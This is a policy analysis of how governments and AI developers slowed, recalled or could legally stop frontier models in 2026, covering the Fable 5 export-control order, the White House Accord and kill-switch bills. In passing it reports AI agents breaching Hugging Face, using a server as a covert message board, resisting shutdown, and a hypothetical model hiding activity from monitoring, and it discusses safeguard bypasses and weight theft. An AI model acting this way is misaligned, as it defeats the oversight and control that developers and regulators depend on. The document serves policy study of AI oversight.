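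According to Perez, however, the delay rested on voluntary agreements, and the executive order gave the government no power to impose it. Both descriptions can be true. OpenAI was probably legally free to release GPT-5.6 on June 26, but it had good reason to expect trouble if it did. Nobody outside the government knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

The legal forum Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required licenses without a statute authorizing them, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. This protection is limited because a court can act only if somebody sues. A company that expects clearance within two weeks has little reason to start a case that might take months and would annoy the officials whose clearance it needs.

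Without rules, officials can also favor their friends. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a new model before an election, or delays one company's product but not that of a rival in which the president has invested. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly expects any regulatory choke point to become a political tool eventually. Khan called the new approval process "opaque, almost vibes-based". In September, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

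Secrecy weakens a slowdown policy in other ways. A developer that does not know which results will lead officials to hold a model cannot plan its safety work around them, and a careless developer has no clear penalty to fear. OpenAI had also shown officials its plans and the model's abilities before the launch. If the next company concludes that it would lose two weeks of sales by doing the same, it may share less information, or share it later.

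Informality has some advantages. OpenAI began the restricted preview two days after Altman told staff about the request, and few formal procedures would be as quick. Keeping the hacking test classified makes it harder for developers to train models to pass it, and avoids telling attackers what a model can do. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides, on what grounds, and how a company can appeal.

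The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. If officials could act first and a court reviewed the order soon afterwards, the government could move almost as fast as it did in June. It could also use the power against a developer that refused a request.

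### Objections to certification

Critics of pre-release review had raised two objections before Trump signed the order. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) responded to reports that the administration might copy the Food and Drug Administration's process for approving medicines. A drug has fixed chemical properties and risks whose limits researchers can measure, whereas a language model's behavior depends on a nearly endless range of inputs, and even its developer can't predict all of it. Lyons concludes that a government certificate would give "at most a false sense of security".

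The GPT-5.6 case supports this objection. Officials cleared the customer version, but the Hugging Face attack two days after its release involved copies of the same model without the usual safeguards.

But a slowdown order requires only evidence that a model is dangerous, which is easier to establish than that it is safe. If testers get a model to break into a well-protected system, they have a reason to delay its release, but they learn little if they fail. Officials could report only what they found, without claiming that the model is otherwise safe. That becomes difficult once a company has to wait for their approval, because customers will take the approval as a sign that the model is safe.

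Lyons also objects that review favors large firms. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford the cost of compliance more easily than a startup can, and standard requirements leave companies fewer ways to compete. This seems a minor problem for developers as long as the rules apply only to the most capable models, because a few weeks of testing adds little to the cost of building one. It is a bigger problem for customers. About 20 organizations could use GPT-5.6 for two weeks while their competitors could not, and the government had a say in which organizations got access.

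Lyons would rely on the companies themselves, backed by lawsuits when something goes wrong. Anthropic found the danger in Mythos Preview through its own tests and withheld the model from the public without a government mandate. This is good evidence about Anthropic in April 2026, but a mandate is mainly for companies that would behave differently. Lawsuits also begin only after someone has been harmed.

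The James Madison Institute prefers a middle course borrowed from the writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier. Developers would share models that have significant new abilities with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few weeks before release, so that the government could identify threats and prepare. This would need no new law. It would probably work well with a cooperative developer, and most of what officials achieved with GPT-5.6 was of this kind. If a developer wanted to release a dangerous model anyway, officials would have a few weeks' notice but no means of stopping the release.

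### The White House Accord

The next federal step was voluntary as well. On September 29, 2026, after a summer of hacking incidents, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

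1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior, including whether it accesses systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord had no dates at first. On December 3, officials met the companies and the White House announced the following deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

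| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

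The January deadline comes 124 days after the signing. At the growth rate METR measured in November, the time horizons of the best models would more than double in that period. The companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish.

The accord goes further than the review of GPT-5.6 in that its first layer covers training as well as deployment, according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A diligent auditor might have asked in June why OpenAI's agents were using a server as a message board. But the companies hire the auditors, who therefore have the same reason to be lenient as other private verifiers. The auditors also report to the board committee, and nothing in the four layers requires them to tell the government what they find. Better audits could therefore help a company discover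 a danger sooner without officials hearing of it any sooner.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new legal requirements, although the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Dario Amodei of Anthropic stressed that it was only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but named no members (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

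None of these arrangements can compel a slowdown. A developer can decline to sign a testing agreement, and the executive order bars interpreting its framework as a licensing power. A company that missed the accord's deadlines would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, which OpenAI took seriously in June. But if an auditor hired under the accord finds a dangerous model in training, the company's managers and directors still decide whether to stop.

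## A government order after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government did compel a developer once in 2026. On June 12, two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1. Officials acted about a day after they heard of a possible danger, but Fable 5 was already public by then.

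### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which Anthropic rates above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a program in which organizations use Anthropic's models to find and patch flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was the public version, and its safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous requests and pass them to an older model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months before the release, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for it.

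Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 after the launch. Its researchers found a way around some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with White House officials during a call about something else, and that they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

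| Date (2026, Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 11 | Jassy tells Bessent about the bypass |
| June 12, about 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| June 12, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the export-control letter |
| June 12, about 10 pm | Users lose access |
| June 14 | Senior Anthropic engineers are in Washington for talks |
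| June 16 | The talks stall; Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| June 26 | Commerce lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early on June 12 trying to get Anthropic to pull the model, but a source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the demand came without warning.

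Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to the models, including those living in the United States and the company's own employees. US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The letter did not explicitly require a withdrawal, but it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company cut off everyone's access. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called Lutnick that night after realizing the models would have to go offline. Lutnick answered that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

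Mythos 5 came back first, to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick said he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). Mythos 5 was the less protected model, but officials could check who would receive it. On June 30, Anthropic was still negotiating access for other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

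### How serious was the bypass?

The government's stated concern was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use or obtain the models. Lutnick gave this warning in the letter, which Freifeld (2026) saw and describes in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave a fuller public account, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarizes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", that Anthropic refused to fix it or pull the model, and that officials used export controls as a last resort. A source close to Anthropic denied to Axios that the company had refused to resolve the issue (*They screwed us*, 2026).

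Officials already distrusted Anthropic. The company had given them a list of 111 organizations that would get access to the earlier Mythos model, then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic says it cut the firm off promptly when asked. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's finding may therefore have prompted an order that some officials already wanted.

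Anthropic replied on the evening of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It argued that the few software flaws found in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal bypass. Anthropic believed that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model.

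The argument about narrowness depends on how the safeguards work. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which leaves a margin of safety around the dangerous ones. A minor bypass lets through only requests within that margin. A more serious one unlocks a particular harmful ability, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classified Amazon's finding as minor.

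Later tests supported this, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a lot of money at stake. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. More than 100 security experts asked the government to lift the order and wrote that Mythos models were "not uniquely good at these tasks" (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*).

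If Anthropic's comparison is right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing, but the government still had some reason to worry. Within two days, Amazon had found a gap that thousands of hours of testing had either missed or passed over, and a foreign intelligence service could search for longer. The model behind the safeguards had all the abilities of Mythos 5. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models caused less concern because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. These are fair reasons for caution about the safeguards as a whole, but they do not show that the bypass Amazon's researchers found was itself dangerous.

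In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Mowshowitz accepts parts of both cases. Mowshowitz argues that the White House needs to be able to demand that a company take a model like this offline and deserves some deference when it asserts an emergency, so Anthropic should have complied when officials first asked. But Mowshowitz thinks the evidence, once it came out, showed no real bypass. A short voluntary pause might have let both sides examine the report before anyone wrote an export-control letter.

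### Secret evidence and an untested power

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence, and it had to work out for itself which report had probably led to the order. This was unfair to the company and delayed its response, since engineers can't fix a flaw until they know what it is.

Just Security noted that the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it now needs a license. Such letters are normally kept secret, and the department had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China. They take effect without the public consultation that a new rule would require, so officials could move from a phone call to a binding order in a day.

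Publication left most of the questions unanswered. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that Lutnick relied on a provision about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet restricted all foreign nationals and didn't explain which military uses the models made possible. It also doubts that the rules cover ordinary use of a hosted model. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, but someone who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

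The government could reply that users can extract some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code, with much work, from the version that computers run, and the rules on deemed exports still exempt that version. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter was so badly drafted that "it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all".

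Rozenshtein considers the legal theory plausible on its face, especially for the weights. But a control limited to the weights would have affected only foreign staff at Anthropic, possibly including researchers needed to fix the problem, and not ordinary users. Rozenshtein also points out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers did not think existing law covered it. Another company, Legion Legaltech, challenged the order in court on June 23, a week before Commerce lifted it.

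Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted officials to do so under a statute, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had called for such a power in an essay days before the letter arrived. A company that favors regulation in general may still object to every particular use of it, but Anthropic's complaint about disclosure seems right, because officials could have shown it the full evidence in confidence on June 12 without helping any attacker.

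### A fast and blunt order

The government acted quickly by the standard of the time budget. Amazon found the bypass within two days of release, and officials issued the order about a day later. But the time budget for misuse by the public had run out on June 9. For a little over three days, anyone with an account could have looked for the same gap, and no order could erase what they had learned. Anthropic knew of no bypass that had led to harm. It had also required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, so it could look for misuse afterwards.

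The order was poorly matched to the problem. The suspected flaw was in the classifiers that screen hacking requests, but the order restricted access by nationality. On paper, an American criminal could still use Fable 5, while a security engineer in an allied country could not. The order also covered Mythos 5, although the safeguards Amazon had bypassed were on Fable 5 and the Mythos partners were using their version to protect their own systems. Fear of diversion abroad might explain the inclusion of Mythos 5, but not why US partners had to wait two weeks. People familiar with the dispute told Axios that the government had acted hastily and should have used a more precise measure.

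A narrower order might have required Anthropic to block everything related to hacking until it had repaired the classifiers. Fortune (2026) reported that at launch, at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, with no request passed to the older model. Stricter blocking would have interrupted more sessions, but most customers could probably have kept working. Nobody outside the talks knows whether officials considered this, or whether Anthropic could have made such a block reliable within a day.

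Much of the disruption fell on customers. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, all of whom lost it overnight, though they kept the company's older models. Few businesses could have come to depend on a new model in three days, so the same order in September would have done more damage. Some disruption continued after July 1, because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

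The order affected the company's internal operations more than the GPT-5.6 request did, because it barred foreign employees from using the two models. But like that request, it didn't restrict the training of the company's next model.

The shutdown changed how Anthropic deals with the government. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that the risk of another shutdown threatened those plans. It then promised to give officials more access to its most capable models and their safeguards before broad release, and to tell them promptly about significant bypasses. This should help the government find the next problem earlier, but the shutdown could also discourage other companies from reporting problems. Amazon engineers joked that their employer had "snitched", and a company that has seen a modest finding take a partner's product off the market may hesitate to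 tell an official about the next one.

### The same fix before release

Fable 5 returned 19 days after the directive. In that time Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to a US official quoted by Axios, the company arrived in Washington wanting to prove it had already resolved the issue. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency found the changes inadequate and asked for more. The heads of several agencies then approved one by one. Nobody has published how many of the 19 days went into training and testing the classifier and how many went into meetings.

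Suppose, for illustration, that the technical work took a week. If testers had found the bypass a month before launch, Anthropic could have fixed it without delaying the release. If they had found it the day before, the launch would have slipped by a week plus the time officials took to check the fix. If the fix had needed all 19 days, customers would have waited just as long for the model, but none would have lost a working service and nobody could have used the bypass in the meantime.

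Approval might also have been faster. The public withdrawal turned a classifier problem into a dispute among several departments, which was still unresolved when Amodei and President Trump were both at the G7 summit in France. One source told Axios that the government brought in far more agencies than it normally would for a single technical issue. Before launch, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation might have handled the problem with Anthropic's engineers, though the earlier quarrel over Mythos access makes this less certain.

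It is also possible that nobody would have made the fix. Officials had tested Fable 5 before its release. A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld that officials had approved it, while another told Axios only that they had not objected. If a tester had reported the same behavior in May, Anthropic might have classed it as a harmless intrusion into the safety margin, and officials might have agreed.

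Earlier testing therefore needs agreement on which findings matter. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposal would score a bypass on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first point, but it might score higher on the last, since Amazon's researchers needed only two days. Officials and companies could still disagree about a bypass's total score, but they could agree before a launch on how high a score should stop it.

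Amazon's speed also suggests that a short test before the public launch would have been an easy precaution. Anthropic could have given Amazon, already a Glasswing partner, and a few others a week or two to attack the finished safeguards. OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6 later that month provided an opportunity for this kind of testing.

### Why Anthropic could recall the models

Fable 5 ran only on servers belonging to Anthropic or its cloud partners, so the company could cut off every user within hours. This also let the company restore access in stages, starting with chosen organizations. The new classifier ran on the same servers, so it covered all users at once without anyone installing an update.

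None of this works once the weights are outside the developer's control.

| | Hosted model | Published weights | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can end existing use | The developer, within hours | Each holder of a copy | Whoever holds the copies |
| Who gets a later safeguard | Every user | Users who choose to install it | Nobody, in practice |
| What a withdrawal order achieves | Ends access | Removes the official download | Nothing for the stolen copy |

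The think tank R Street criticized the June order, arguing that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, as with goods that inspectors can track by serial number. Fable 5's servers were a chokepoint, so the order worked as a shutdown, whatever its legal merits. The criticism is much stronger for models with published weights. A government could make the developer take down the download page and press large hosting companies to remove their copies. But people who had downloaded the model in the first three days could keep running it on their own machines, and those most interested in misusing it would have the least reason to comply.

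Theft would be worse than publication in one respect. A developer that publishes weights can leave dangerous abilities out of the public version, but a thief takes whatever is on the server. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying model, and the classifiers that made Fable 5 safer are separate systems, so someone who stole only the weights of Fable 5 would have something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic had also trained the model to decline dangerous requests, but a person with the weights can weaken this training by training the model further. The developer might not notice the theft for weeks, and the thief would ignore any order. A government therefore has to act before the theft by requiring better security.

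## Laws that require early reports or allow a stop

The US government used an export rule to stop Fable 5 in June 2026 because Congress had given it no power designed for dangerous AI models. Even a well-designed power is of little use if officials learn of the danger too late, so it matters both when a law requires developers to report and what it then lets officials order. American states have set rules only for when developers must report.

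### Existing laws

The European Union's AI Act requires the earliest notice. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model's training passes 10²⁵ operations (single calculations such as an addition), or after the company learns that it will. The Commission should therefore often receive the notice before training ends, although it won't learn from the notice whether the model is dangerous.

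Developers of such models must also report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025, sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm. Under the Act, an incident is serious only if it leads to harm such as a death or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. The code also covers serious security breaches, including theft of a model's weights.

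Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can evaluate a model itself, and it can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Formally, this is a request, but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has no deadline for deciding. Its power covers the European market, so it can keep a model from European customers but has no clear way to stop a company in California from training the model or using it internally.

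California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If someone faces imminent death or serious injury, they must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, requires each report to state whether the incident involved internal use. It also lets members of the public file reports, so the administrator of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used could, at least in theory, have filed one.

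Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Few other laws cover models that have not been released to customers. But six weeks of internal use can begin and end between two summaries.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. If a model deceives its developer, that counts even without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and began in a test of hacking ability, so OpenAI could argue that SB 53 did not require it to report the attack.

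SB 53 gives nobody the power to stop a model. The attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer breaks its own published safety framework. Apart from a lawsuit, an official who learns of a danger can only try to persuade the company or pass the warning to someone with more authority.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text from the New York State Senate defines catastrophic risk much as California's law does. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, but New York officials will not be able to suspend a model either.

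In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Before training a model, developers would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown." They would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of their use.

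The incidents of summer 2026 revived the idea of a kill switch. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Newsom told agencies in September to draft new rules, including a kill switch like the one he had vetoed. The recommendations he published on November 18, covered in LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), do not yet give any official the power to use such a switch.

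### Bills in Congress

The main federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

Under this bill, a developer would have to report a critical safety incident to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. Loss of control would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. The largest developers' private verifiers would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of concluding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

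The Secretary could then stop the model in stages:

1. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary must first give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and show the developer all the information behind the order.
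3. A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the court decides otherwise.

This power would cover development and internal use as well as release. The Secretary could limit an order to one activity, for example by barring a model from AI research while customers continued to use it. An order would also apply to later models trained substantially on the stopped model's outputs, which would close an obvious loophole. The penalty for defying an order would be up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could lead to prison.

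The bill would replace some state rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as the bill's targets. State attorneys general could still receive the federal reports and sue over violations. But the ban on state reporting rules has no separate start date, and Commerce would have up to 180 days to set up its own reporting channel, so developers might not have to report to anyone in the meantime.

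The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down completely. OpenAI's failed shutdowns in July and September showed why companies need these abilities. After an order, the government would have to check that the company complied, for example through an inspection. It could fine a company that disobeyed up to $20 million a day.

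The bill is weak as an early warning system. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred" outside structured testing. The bill also covers only companies that offer their technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it could miss a developer that kept its best models only for its own research. A company like OpenAI would be covered because of its products, but it might dispute whether an unreleased model counts, or whether an attack that began in a test took place outside testing.

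Anthropic has circulated a third text among lawmakers. Rijo (2026) points out in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the 37-page draft never names the company, but a spokesperson confirmed its involvement, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Outside evaluators would assess models every 180 days and have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent risk. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

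| Law or bill | Trigger for telling the authority | Deadline | Stage covered | Strongest power | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Large training run; serious incident | Two weeks; "without undue delay" | Mainly models for the EU market | Restrict, withdraw or recall | European Commission |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Internal use and release | Fines | Court, at the attorney general's request |
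| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incident | 72 hours | Internal use and release | Fines | Court, at the attorney general's request |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Critical safety incident; verifier's finding of imminent risk | 72 hours | Development, internal use and release | Suspend any of these | Secretary of Commerce |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Incident outside testing | 15 days | Systems of companies that sell access | Shut down the system | Secretary of Homeland Security |
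| Anthropic's draft | Evaluator's finding of imminent risk | 72 hours after the assessment | Release and use | Suspend for an initial 45 days | Federal court |

### One danger under three laws

Suppose both bills are already in force and a developer begins using a new model internally, planning to release it on day 42. On day 10, staff discover that the model has been hiding some of its activity from the company's monitoring during ordinary programming work, and they judge that this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The company reports on the last permitted day, and officials always take 14 days to decide.

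| | SB 53 | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff find the danger | Day 10 | Day 10 | Day 10 |
| Latest date for the report | Day 25 | Day 25 | Day 13 |
| Binding order | None possible | Day 39 | Day 27 |
| Days from discovery to order | – | 29 | 17 |
| Days left before release | – | 3 | 15 |

The 12-day difference between the two bills comes entirely from the reporting deadline. The Kill Switch Act would leave officials only three days before release, and a developer could use up that time by arguing that the act doesn't cover a model it has not yet released. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could give the developer a week to fix the problem and still act eight days before release.

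Suppose that on day 10 the model does nothing wrong, but a routine test shows that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. This result is not an incident under any of the three. Homeland Security could not issue an order, because nothing has happened outside testing. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, officials might learn of the result only in the next summary of internal risks, up to three months later and long after the release.

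The FRONTIER Act's verifiers could shorten that delay. If a verifier saw the result immediately and took a week to judge it, the referral would reach the Secretary by day 20 and an order could follow on day 34. The Secretary could also act on an employee's tip, since the power does not depend on an official report. But smaller developers would have no verifier, and a verifier might not see the result for weeks. A duty to report specified test results within 72 hours would be simpler. Without that duty, officials learn about a model that has misbehaved sooner than about one that is only capable of great harm.

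If OpenAI had treated its June 27 alert as a loss of control, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report by June 30. The agents breached Hugging Face 11 days after that deadline, so officials who took two weeks to decide would still have acted too late, on July 14. OpenAI's staff, who let the run continue, might not have reported the alert at all.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

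Perez's finding that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of incidents is based on about 1,400 recorded cases of AI harm, of which 1,213 remained after screening. Two language models from different laboratories classified the cases independently, following a protocol that Perez had fixed in advance.

Perez also surveyed 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping an AI system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when the system may run again. The EU AI Act, for example, requires a "stop" button or similar procedure for high-risk systems, which it regulates separately from general-purpose models. But the Act does not settle who may trigger the stop or who is responsible if nobody acts in time.

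The 80% figure probably overstates how often people fail to stop dangerous systems. A collection of harms leaves out most cases in which someone intervened before harm occurred, and a written account may omit that someone switched the system off. Two language models can also make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two experts who checked the original events.

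The incidents also range from misinformation to physical accidents. They cannot show how likely a government is to stop a frontier developer in time, which is a different task from stopping a faulty product. The count of seven in 40 is more relevant, although it counts a minor guideline the same as a major statute.

The two House bills would fill some of these gaps. The Kill Switch Act would make a company preserve the model's weights and its records of what the system did. The FRONTIER Act would require every order to state the conditions for lifting it, and would require the Secretary to lift it once the developer meets them. OpenAI's own pauses had no such condition that an outsider could check.

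### How much proof an order should require

Anyone may press the emergency button on an escalator without evidence or permission. Perez uses this example to show that people can still fail to stop it in time or stop it without cause. In February 2026, riders at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man later died. Pressing the button without cause can also injure people. Both errors are possible with a frontier model, but the stakes are higher and the evidence is harder to interpret.

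A law has to settle how sure officials must be of a harm and how near the harm must be. Anthropic's position on the second point seems to have changed during 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that in June the company wanted governments to be able to block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) describes the company's later draft bill, which requires a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

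Waiting until harm is imminent uses up warning time. In the earlier time-budget example, the point of no return was six months of development away, and eight months of safety work remained. Under both of the laws compared below, officials take one month to decide.

| When officials may begin to act | Highest safe speed | Resulting postponement |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as someone detects a significant risk | five eighths | 3 months |
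| Once the harm is two months away | one eighth | 7 months |

The stricter law spares developers some false alarms. But when the danger is real, the developer has to slow down much more and loses four extra months. If the harm arrives faster than expected, there may be no time left.

The draft adds more obstacles in court. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) notes that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the judge would not also have to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make a court order harder to get than it is today, because it would prevent state courts and legislatures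 from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

Court proceedings also take time. In the example above, suppose an evaluator finishes an assessment on day 10 and reports by day 13. If the Commerce Department needs 14 days to prepare its case and the judge takes another 14, the suspension comes on day 41, one day before release. A judge could move faster in an emergency, but would first have to understand a technical dispute between the government and a company with far more expertise.

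Anthropic has promised to change the draft since it leaked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, described the draft as a translation of the company's existing proposals and said it did not include everything the company eventually wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that this is inadequate because an opening proposal signals what a company would accept.

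The events of June are the best argument for a demanding standard. Officials forced Fable 5 offline over a bypass that later looked minor, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the officials gave the public no explanation. A government that can act on suspicion can also punish a company it dislikes, and a judge who owes officials no deference protects against that. Anthropic has a financial interest in such protection, but so would any developer that an administration treated unfairly.

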